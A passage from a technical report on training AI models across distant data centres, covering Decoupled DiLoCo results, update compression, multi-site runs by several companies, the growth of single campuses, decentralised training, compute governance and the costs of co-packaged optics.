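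For each fragment, the synchroniser waits for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, to report that they are ready. The quorum was usually one learner out of eight, so a run could continue after seven had failed. The synchroniser then waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part. This grace window uses only spare time. A fragment has two training steps to make its journey, so

spare time = 2 × (time per step) − (time to reach the quorum) − (time to exchange the fragment)

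If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum 1 second and the exchange 4 seconds, there are 5 spare seconds, and the window must be shorter than that.

Finally, the synchroniser combines the learners' changes. A learner's weight depends on what it has done since it last received the fragment:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a learner completes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. Its weight is its total tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions, which gives 24 × 1 = 24. A learner that was offline half the time completes 12 such steps, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. A learner that ran all 24 steps with half its chips also processes 12 million tokens in total, but only half a million per step, so its weight is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The formula gives more weight to tokens processed in fewer, larger steps, which the team counts as higher-quality work.

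The learners' changes are almost at right angles to each other, so the plain average of eight changes is only about a third as long as each change. The team therefore averages their lengths and directions separately for most of the model. Doing so clearly improved the results with 16 learners.

In a test on two generations of Google's TPUs, goodput was 84% when the synchroniser waited for all eight learners. A quorum of one without a grace window raised goodput to 100%, but the model's average score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0.

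### Which results are real

Google's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives four main results. Two of them come from simulations.

| Result | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulation with eight data centres |
| Goodput under frequent failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation with 1.2 million chips |
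| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training of Gemma 4 models |
| Speed across four US regions | Baseline | More than 20 times faster | Real training of a 12-billion-parameter model |

The 0.3-point difference on benchmarks is too small to mean much. In the paper's tests of a 5-billion-parameter model, the average score on vision tasks under ordinary training alone varied between 58.5 and 59.4, depending on the simulated failures.

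In the four-region run, eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains trained one model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. All the exchanges took place while the learners were computing, and the run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre. This is good evidence that ordinary connections between data centres are enough for a model of that size. The twentyfold speed-up is much less informative. The paper calls it a "somewhat contrived comparison" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, which a company planning a large run would do. For the four-region run, the paper reports only speed and gives no benchmark scores for the resulting model.

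The bandwidth figures apply to a model with 5 billion parameters, steps of one second and chips that compute 95% of the time. With steps of five seconds, the requirements fall to 40 and 0.17 gigabits per second. A frontier model would need far more bandwidth, but the method would still transform Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. If the updates to the design's 72 trillion parameters took 4 bits each and crossed each link once every 24 steps of 4.8 seconds, a link would carry

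72 × 10¹² × 4 / (24 × 4.8) = 2.5 × 10¹² bits per second.

This is about 1/2,400 of the 6 petabits in the original design. Four of the 64 channels on one fibre pair could carry it, and the whole network would need 184 long-distance transceivers instead of 353,280. Even if batches could not grow beyond DeepSeek's 63 million tokens, one fibre pair per link would be enough. The calculation assumes that partial sums can also travel in 4 bits and that the method works with 23 sites and a model thousands of times larger than any in these papers.

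### The goodput comparison

The simulation behind the 88% figure assumes each chip fails once a year on average, so with 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. In the simplest form of data parallelism, every failure stops the whole cluster. An elastic system removes the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster still pauses for tens of seconds. With eight decoupled learners, only the affected learner pauses.

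| Simulated chips | Data parallelism, not elastic | Data parallelism, elastic | Eight decoupled learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The announcement compares 88% with 27%, which implies that decoupling makes a cluster 3.3 times as productive. The fair comparison is with the 58% for elastic training, because Google already had that system and described it in its report on Gemini 2.5. The paper also uses it as the main baseline. Compared with elastic training, decoupling makes a cluster about 1.5 times as productive, and only 1.11 times as productive at 150,000 chips.

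The gain also depends on the failure rate, which the team calls aggressive. If chips failed an eighth as often, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have as many failures per hour as the simulated cluster of 150,000, and elastic training would lose little. Faster restarts would also narrow the difference.

Decoupling would also help on a single campus, so the goodput figures are not a reason to build in several places. They do weaken the objection that an outage at one site would stop the whole run. In the earlier example of 23 sites that each work 99% of the time, a run that needed every site would progress only 79% of the time. With decoupled sites, about 99% of the computing would continue.

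### How rough an update can be

Part of the bandwidth saving comes from sending each value in fewer bits. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, using 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, using 2 bits raised it by 32%, and using 1 bit raised it by 83%.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) examines compression in terms of what training requires of the optical link. Engineers design long-distance links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. To find out how much of this reliability training needs, Reddy simulated four sites exchanging updates with a central hub over 1,000 kilometres of fibre.

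On a small task trained to completion, 5 bits per value were enough, raising the loss by 0.4%, compared with 1.8% for 4 bits. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 lets each channel carry three times as many values per second. Missing 2% of the exchanges, equivalent to about a week of downtime a year, raised the loss by 0.8%, which is within the margin of error. Designing the link for that much downtime adds only 6% to its capacity, so nearly all the benefit comes from compression. Streaming DiLoCo was already sending 4 bits per value in 2025.

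The study's most useful warning is that data errors can make training fail. In Reddy's format, each group of 32 values is multiplied by a shared 8-bit scale. An error in one value adds a little noise, but an error in the scale can make all 32 values enormous. All eight runs on the small task failed when one in a thousand scale bits, at scattered positions, was wrong. The only language-model run that tested scale errors failed with one wrong scale bit in a million. Networks should therefore discard damaged data and miss the exchange, because training tolerates a missing update much better than a wildly wrong one.

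All this evidence comes from tiny models. The small task used a network with 22,000 parameters. Reddy trained a 70-million-parameter language model from scratch, but only in a single series of runs that stopped far from completion. Tests on models of up to a billion parameters covered only brief fine-tuning. The 70-million-parameter model tolerated even 1-bit updates early in training, but the 22,000-parameter network did not, and Google's 1-bit and 2-bit results suggest that larger models would not either. Reddy says the main measurement still missing is the precision a language model needs late in training.

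### Tests outside Google

The most thorough outside test comes from Mila and two universities in Montreal. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) kept total compute fixed and increased the number of workers to 128. They also tested IsoLoCo, their own version of DiLoCo. The table shows the increase in loss over ordinary data parallelism.

| Workers | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 512 million parameters |
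|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | 4.3% | 2.8% | −0.2% |
| 32 | 6.8% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 128 | 16.5% | not tested | not tested |

These results confirm Google's finding that larger models are affected less, but they also show that the loss grows quickly with the number of workers. Epoch AI's 23 sites would fall between the rows for 16 and 32. Judging by how much Horoi and colleagues' ordinary models improved with size, a 512-million-parameter DiLoCo run would need roughly twice the compute to make up for using 16 workers and three times for 32. That would cancel most of the benefit of having more sites.

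However, the experiments with the most workers are a poor guide to frontier training. Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed batch among the workers, so when there were 128, each processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, or two passages of text. Such small batches make each worker's steps very noisy. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a simplified version of DiLoCo, adding workers increases noise if the total batch stays the same. By contrast, each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would process almost 50 million tokens per step.

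IsoLoCo removes much of the loss by changing how it combines the workers' updates. For each table of parameters, it splits the average update into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the few strongest directions. The Decoupled DiLoCo team also tried this method but found that its own averaging worked better. The team suggests that such techniques suit models that train separately for longer than its learners do.

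Results also differ on how long workers can train between exchanges. In the original DiLoCo experiments, exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a much larger increase with eight single-GPU workers, from 18.65 with exchanges every 100 steps to 28.17 with exchanges every 1,000. Horoi and colleagues found a milder effect, with loss rising 2% when the interval increased from 30 to 240 steps. An interval that works in one set-up may therefore not work in another. Google's most recent experiments use intervals of 24 steps.

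The clearest negative result comes from *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which compared ordinary training with DiLoCo on a small open-source chatbot with about 550 million parameters. After pre-training and further training on dialogue and practice questions, the ordinary model scored 33% on MMLU, a test with four choices per question, while the DiLoCo model scored 25%, the same as guessing. Switching the DiLoCo model to ordinary training after pre-training did not help. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

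A simpler explanation is that their DiLoCo model was already worse after pre-training. Its pre-training loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's, while Charles and colleagues found a difference of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight workers. Acker and colleagues exchanged updates less often, every 100 steps instead of 30, and reused the earlier study's settings without retuning them. The Decoupled DiLoCo team makes a similar point and reports better results after post-training its 5-billion-parameter models. Without simulated failures, its DiLoCo model scored 35.4% on school mathematics, against 23.8% for the ordinary model, but 18.6% against 21.4% on a test of knowledge. The mathematics score fell to 28.7% when the team simulated failures during pre-training, so single scores vary a lot. The knowledge score was lower in both DiLoCo models, which is worth testing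 at larger scale.

*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to DiLoCo in which nodes exchange only the fast-moving components of the gradient and keep the rest locally. It reports a loss similar to that of full synchronisation, with much faster training.

### The distance to frontier models

The largest matched comparison in these papers, by compute, is Google's test of a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took more than 10,000 times as much compute, and its 10-gigawatt design is for a training run over a million times larger than Google's. Contributors to a decentralised project have used low-communication methods over the internet to train a larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B. But measuring any loss of quality requires an equally large synchronous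 run for comparison, which becomes very expensive at frontier scale.

Evidence is also limited on how well training works across many sites. Google made comparisons with eight learners only on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It tested 16 learners only on a 2-billion-parameter model and found slightly worse results, which the team expects larger models and more data to correct. That expectation calls for caution because Charles and colleagues' prediction for four workers failed.

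Mixture-of-experts models, the type in Epoch AI's design, pose a further difficulty because training has to spread tokens evenly among their specialised sub-networks, the experts, and each learner can do this only for its own data. The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested two such models, which use 2.8 billion and 3.8 billion parameters for each token. The smaller one scored slightly below ordinary training on text tasks, averaging 67.9% against 68.4%, and slightly above it on vision tasks. The team calls this success potentially surprising. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which each expert belongs to one node. The nodes average the parameters they share and take each expert's parameters from the node that owns it.

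A developer with several sites could group those close enough for fast links into a single worker, with the sites exchanging gradients at every step. Only a few such clusters would then need to use DiLoCo over long distances. Two workers matched one at 10 billion parameters, so a pair of large regional clusters would be closest to what the experiments have tested.

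## Sites that have been linked, and how large single campuses have become

Google has trained several generations of its Gemini models across more than one data centre, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Google used ordinary synchronous training. Other operators have built networks that could support a single training run across distant sites, but they have not named a frontier model trained that way. Over the same period, the largest single campuses have passed a gigawatt.

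### Frontier models trained across data centres

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first generation, describes how Google divided the work among superpods, which are large blocks of TPUs with very fast internal links. Google split the model among the chips in each superpod and the data among superpods in several data centres. The superpods then combined their gradients over Google's own network, which was fast enough for synchronous training.

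*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later run on several pods of 8,960 chips each, again in multiple data centres. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on rearranging the cluster after failures, and half on rare cases when automatic recovery failed. Around 4.5% of the computed steps repeated earlier work, so about 89% of the total time produced progress.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a similar figure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which ran at a smaller scale. The drop from 97% to 93% doesn't show how much distance slowed training, because larger clusters break down more often, and the Gemini 2.5 run had hardware interruptions several times an hour. But the 93.4% may include time when chips were waiting for gradients in the middle of a step, so the links may still have caused some delay.

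The Gemini 2.5 run also suggests that engineers can find faulty chips quickly across linked sites. When a training step looked suspicious, the system immediately reran it and compared the results chip by chip. It reran about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those reruns exposed real hardware errors. Google found faulty chips within minutes, whereas finding them in earlier large runs could take many hours.

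Google has not published how many sites it used, how far apart they were or how fast the links were. The sites may have been close together. Google has data centres in Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln, Nebraska, and in Council Bluffs, Iowa, all within about 100 kilometres of one another. Epoch AI estimates that in mid-2026 these four sites had the computing power of about 510,000 H100s, two-thirds as much as the largest single campus at the time. There is no public evidence that Google trained a Gemini model across these four sites, but a developer with sites like these could assemble a very large cluster without long-distance links.

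Kryś and colleagues could not find the distance between the data centres used to train GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published the bandwidth between them.

### Nvidia's trial over 1,000 kilometres

The clearest measurement of how much distance slows training comes from a trial Nvidia described in 2025. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 first on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data centre, then on 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The split cluster ran at over 96% of the speed of the single one, with its GPUs achieving 49% of their peak arithmetic speed, compared with 51% in Chicago alone.

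The trial kept tensor parallelism inside each data centre. As with the islands of a single site, the GPUs in each data centre first added up their own gradients, then sent only the totals over the long link.

Nvidia split the gradients into chunks so that one chunk could cross the long link while the GPUs were computing or exchanging other chunks locally. Each site also kept a full set of the running records that training needs for each parameter, so the sites did not have to exchange them.

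The measured round trip took 21 milliseconds. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres of fibre and back, so indirect routes and network equipment roughly doubled the delay. The same doubling in Epoch AI's 23-site design would raise the time per exchange from 216 to 240 milliseconds. That is exactly 5% of a step, so the design would still just meet its target.

This trial needed much less bandwidth than a frontier run would. If Nvidia used 16 bits per value, each site had to send 5.4 terabits per step. With a ten-second step, that would be 544 gigabits per second, about 1% of what one fibre pair can carry. Epoch AI's design has a gradient more than 200 times as large and less than half the time per step. Nvidia published neither the link's bandwidth nor the length of a step, so outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity the trial had. The trial also used about 3,000 GPUs,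 while the largest campuses now have hundreds of thousands.

### Networks that could carry one run

Microsoft makes the boldest claims about linked sites. Its Fairwater data centre near Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and a dedicated fibre network connects it to a Fairwater site in Wisconsin, more than 1,000 kilometres away. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at the company, says that the largest models now need several data centres and that developers need to be able to train across regions. According to the announcement, Microsoft built the second site so far from the first because of the availability of land and power.

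But Microsoft did not name any model trained this way in its announcement, which it made before the Wisconsin site was ready. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had no AI computing in operation in late January 2026 and the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s by April. Adding the 769,000 that Epoch AI now attributes to Atlanta gives about 1.2 million, less than the largest single campus has today.

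The network also has other uses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and describes moving this work between sites to keep the GPUs busy. A link with several uses can pay for itself even if no pre-training run uses it.

Neither document gives the bandwidth between Atlanta and Wisconsin. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said at a Microsoft conference in 2025 that the company's AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. That is a fifteenth of the bandwidth of each link in Epoch AI's design, but it would be ample for an existing model. At that speed, the gradient of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take 0.07 seconds to send.

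Meta has published much higher bandwidths, but apparently for shorter distances. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt cluster in several buildings within one larger region. A layer of very large switches joins the buildings' networks, and Meta designed it to carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. Carrying that much would take 20,000 to 60,000 ports of 800 gigabits per second. The bandwidth is roughly three to eight times the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's design, so Epoch AI's figure is now within the range that a large company would build.

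Meta still saves money on the links between buildings, which can typically carry between a fifth and a quarter of the traffic that the network inside each building could send. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes an earlier network in which the links between nearby buildings could carry about a third. According to the paper, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably needs several buildings, so training across buildings is now routine at this scale.

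It is unclear how far apart the parts of Prometheus are. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* described it as several campuses on one network, including some that Meta leases, but presented this as its own inference. For longer routes, Meta uses regional backbones that are separate from its petabit network for multi-site clusters, according to *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, October 2026). A Meta executive told Fierce Network that the company plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometres apart (*To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*).

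Google has also announced more capacity than it has reported using. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that its new Virgo network can join 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Koley and Singh (2026) report in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that the chips within one Virgo network share up to 47 petabits per second, but they give no such figure for the links between sites. They write that Google wants those links because it is much easier to move data over fibre than to move electrical power. The longest Google run with published speeds is still the research run across four US regions, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model.

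Smaller companies can now buy similar links. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a connection of 136 terabits per second, less than the capacity of three fibre pairs, between two data centres run by the computing company WhiteFiber.

In China, a state-backed test network connects 40 cities over about 2,000 kilometres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim is unconfirmed, and Introl sells data centre services. An efficiency figure means little without the size of the model, the number of chips and the frequency of data exchanges. Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) do not seem to have published comparable accounts.

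Of the systems in this table, only Gemini and GPT-4.5 are frontier models that their developers say they trained across data centres.

| System | Distance | Bandwidth between sites | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 | Not published | Not published | Training of frontier models |
| GPT-4.5 | Not published | Not published | Training of a frontier model |
| Nvidia's trial | About 1,000 km | Not published | Speed test with 3,072 GPUs |
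| Microsoft Fairwater | Over 1,000 km | Up to 400 terabits per second across the AI network, none given for this link | Mixed work, no named model |
| Meta Prometheus | Buildings in one region | Designed for 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair of regions | AI cluster, no named multi-site run |
| Google Virgo | Not published | Not published | Stated capacity of over 1 million TPUs |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 136 terabits per second | No named run |
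| Chinese test network | About 2,000 km | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed efficiency claim |

### Work that does not need a fast link

Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning has a long stage in which the machines exchange no gradients. The model first makes many attempts at each task, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training cluster then calculates gradients and updates the parameters. The machines that make the attempts need only a recent copy of the model.

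In asynchronous reinforcement learning, these machines often generate attempts with a version of the model that is two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). They can therefore keep working while new parameters are sent to them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two sites pre-train a trillion-parameter model together, with 16-bit gradients and a step of five seconds. Each site must send 3.2 terabits per second. If one site instead trains the model and the other only generates attempts, the first might send a new 8-bit copy every ten minutes, which takes 13 gigabits per second, about 1/240 as much. Even a billion tokens of text sent back in those ten minutes would need only about 0.05 gigabits per second.

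*TensorHub* (2026) tests this arrangement with training GPUs in one data centre and generating GPUs in another. When every generating GPU fetched its parameters over the slow link, each one waited 7.8 seconds. TensorHub sends only one copy over the link, so two GPUs wait 2.5 seconds and the others then copy the parameters locally. Another version avoids much of the remaining wait by loading the new parameters into a spare copy of the model in the background.

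Generating synthetic data at separate sites is even easier. A site can receive a finished model once, generate text for weeks and send the results back at any time. If the link fails for an hour, the site loses almost no work.

The more of a project's computing goes into generating attempts for reinforcement learning, the less of it needs fast links. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by Prime Intellect with over 800 contributing machines, generating the attempts took four times as much computing as training on them. If a 10-gigawatt project divided its work in the same way, only 2 gigawatts would need to be in one tightly connected cluster, and a single campus could soon be large enough for that. However, INTELLECT-2 trained a 32-billion-parameter model, and the ratio may be very different for a frontier model. Pre-training would also still need its own cluster. In Transformer's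 *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said that reinforcement learning is less well understood than pre-training, so predictions about how it will spread are highly uncertain.

### The size of single campuses

A developer has less reason to link sites if one campus can grow fast enough. Epoch AI found that the largest site's IT power doubled every ten months, but this finding is based on estimates because companies rarely publish their sites' IT power.

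Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and databases. It then studies satellite images, permits and sometimes drone or thermal images. If it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates the IT power from the visible cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat. The chip count gives better estimates but is harder to obtain. Repeated images and filings show when each building came into use. The record at any date is the largest site operating by then.

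According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A factor of 1.4 is about five months of growth at the measured rate. The long-term trend is therefore more reliable than the ranking of any two sites. In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Later that month, it raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which put Colossus 2 first.

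The table combines Epoch AI's lists of the five largest sites now and the five largest at their planned full size. A dash means the site is not on that list.

| Site | Main user | IT power now | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | — |
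| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | — |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft and OpenAI | 636 MW | — |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft and OpenAI | — | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | — | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | — | 1,632 MW (2028) |

These plans fall short of the trend. If the record doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would reach about 4.3 gigawatts by mid-2028. The largest site on the list would then have 2.26 gigawatts, about half as much, which implies a doubling time of 21 months. The shortfall may only reflect how Epoch AI chooses sites, because it includes a planned site only after construction has started. The largest sites take less than two years to build, so a company could start building the largest site of mid-2028 in the coming months. But if no larger project appears soon, single campuses will grow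 more slowly than they have since 2024.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that only a quarter of the proposed power will be in use. This discount is too large for Epoch AI's list, which excludes proposals that exist only on paper.

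Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The growth rates of computing and power imply that computing per megawatt at the largest sites rises by about 40% a year. A developer with a fixed power supply could therefore use more computing for training, but only by replacing its chips.

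Chinese sites get less computing from their power than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 gets about 18 times as much computing from seven times as much power. Matching it with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 3.1 gigawatts, more than any campus in the table will have. Chinese developers who rely on domestic chips therefore have more reason than American developers to link sites.

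The size of a campus is only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings need not be on the same network. Several companies may also share a site. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

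For now, a run as large as Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would need linked sites. The design has 7.4 gigawatts of IT power, as much as six campuses the size of Colossus 2. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have more than enough IT capacity combined, at 15.7 gigawatts, but the five largest account for only 28% of it. The other 94 average about 120 megawatts each and are used by many different companies, so no single developer could simply connect them all.

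### Training over the internet

Decentralised training has grown much faster than frontier training, from a far smaller base. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. By the end of 2025, start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research had completed pre-training runs of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest frontier models had used about 1,000 times as much compute. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

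Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this. A typical home connection can upload about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training DeepSeek V3 with gradient exchanges at every step would take 5,000 years. Low-communication methods remove most of this traffic. During INTELLECT-1, the machines alternated between training separately for 38 minutes and exchanging updates for 7 minutes. Using fewer bits per value and exchanging updates while computing continues could allow the same connections to support much larger models.

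The number of participants is a bigger technical problem. Epoch AI calculates from Charles and colleagues' results that going from one to eight DiLoCo workers has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times the compute of a centralised one. This is a long extrapolation from eight workers, and Horoi and colleagues' tests with up to 128 suggest that even more compute could be needed.

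Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because they would have to persuade enough people to contribute chips. The largest active network in late 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, had about 1/300 of the effective speed of Microsoft's Atlanta site. Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to judge how far such networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4's training. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment. That is roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

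From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large. Combined with longer training runs, that would allow three to six more years of growth at the current rate. Even the upper end would only just bring them level with the frontier, which is still advancing. Such growth might also require paying contributors, as Bitcoin does. A company that can afford tens of billions of dollars of chips has little reason to spread them across the internet, where they would train less efficiently than in its own data centres.

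### What governments can track

Linking large sites makes training runs somewhat harder for governments to follow, but it does not hide them. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, however many sites they use, so governments could monitor their chip purchases. The construction work needed to lay fibre between large sites is also visible. Some legal duties depend on a run's total compute, so splitting the run between sites does not change them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder because it can use smaller sites and ordinary connections. According to Kryś and colleagues, decentralised training may also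 leave no single operator whom a government could hold responsible or order to stop. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring owners to register clusters above set levels of memory or computing power.

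## Cost models and reliability tests of optical links inside a site

The long-distance network in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would cost little more than 1% as much as the buildings and servers. The network inside a site costs far more. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts it at 15% of the cost of a large cluster of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, more than half of it for transceivers. Nvidia and Broadcom now sell switches with co-packaged optics (CPO), which have the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. These switches use much less power per link, but the savings are small compared with the price of the servers, so buyers worry more about reliability.

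### Inside a transceiver

A switch chip produces electrical signals. In most switches, pluggable transceivers at the front panel, 15 to 30 centimetres from the chip, convert these signals to light. A circuit called a SerDes packs the data into a few very fast streams and drives them along copper tracks to the panel. Fast signals weaken considerably even over this distance. Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports a loss of up to 22 decibels for a 200-gigabit channel, at which less than 1% of the signal's power arrives.

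The transceiver therefore contains a digital signal processor (DSP), which restores the signal's shape and timing and corrects errors. A driver and a modulator then imprint the signal on a laser beam. At the other end of the fibre, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and a second DSP cleans it up before it goes to the receiving chip.

The DSP accounts for nearly half the power used by a typical 800-gigabit transceiver. Patel and colleagues describe a cluster of 18,432 GPUs whose main network needs 18,432 transceivers of 800 gigabits per second and 27,648 of 1.6 terabits per second. The DSPs in these transceivers draw about 480 kilowatts in total, or 1.8 kilowatts for every rack of 72 GPUs.

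CPO moves the modulator, the photodetector and their amplifiers, together called the optical engine, next to the switch chip. The electrical signal then loses only about 4 decibels, so about 40% of its power arrives. CPO needs no DSP and can use a weaker SerDes. The laser usually stays in a replaceable module because it is often the first part to fail. An 800-gigabit transceiver draws 16 to 17 watts, while Patel and colleagues estimate 4 to 5 watts for an optical engine and laser carrying the same traffic.

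### Why large savings shrink

In Patel and colleagues' model of a GB300 cluster, the network has three layers of switches and accounts for 15% of the cluster's cost. A fourth layer would raise this to 18%. Transceivers make up 60% of the cost of the three-layer network, or 9% of the cluster's cost. The network uses 9% of the cluster's power, and transceivers use 45% of that, or about 4% of the total. Cheaper, more efficient transceivers could therefore save the operator of a three-layer network at most 9% of the cluster's cost and about 4% of its power.

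CPO saves less than that because it makes the switches cost more and use more power. In a three-layer network, CPO cuts spending on transceivers by 86% but raises spending on switches by 81%. The table compares CPO with a three-layer network that uses ordinary transceivers.

| Reduction in | CPO, three layers | CPO, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Network cost | 31% | 46% |
| Cluster cost | 3% | up to 7% |
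| Network power | 23% | 48% |
| Cluster power | 2% | 4% |

The savings are smaller as a share of the whole cluster because servers account for most of its cost. With two layers, the network makes up 15% of the cluster's cost and 9% of its power use, so saving 46% of the network's cost and 48% of its power saves 7% and 4% for the cluster. The same calculation for three layers gives a cost saving of nearly 5%, not the 3% that Patel and colleagues report. Either figure is small for a company that would have to change how it buys and repairs its network.

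### The price of one switch

The saving also depends on who sells the parts. Patel and colleagues compare two versions of an Nvidia switch with 144 ports of 800 gigabits. The ordinary version needs 72 transceivers of 1.6 terabits, which cost about $72,000 at $1,000 each. A CPO version could carry the same traffic with 36 optical engines of 3.2 terabits, which cost $36,000 in total at about $1,000 each.

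But $36,000 is the cost to the switch maker. At a gross margin of 60%, the maker's costs are 40% of its price, so the buyer pays 36,000 / 0.4 = $90,000 for the optical engines, a quarter more than the transceivers would cost. The two options would cost the buyer the same at a margin of 50%.

CPO is cheaper if the alternative is expensive transceivers. *Opus*, a study of optical switching (Ding and Kataria, 2026), prices one 1.6-terabit model at $2,099. Seventy-two of those would cost about $151,000, compared with $90,000 for CPO. This helps explain why CPO saves money in the cluster model, which assumes Nvidia's relatively expensive transceivers, but not in the switch example, which uses generic ones. A hyperscaler that already gets low prices by making transceiver suppliers compete has the least to gain from CPO. It would also lose bargaining power, because far fewer companies make CPO switches.

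### What a layer of switches costs

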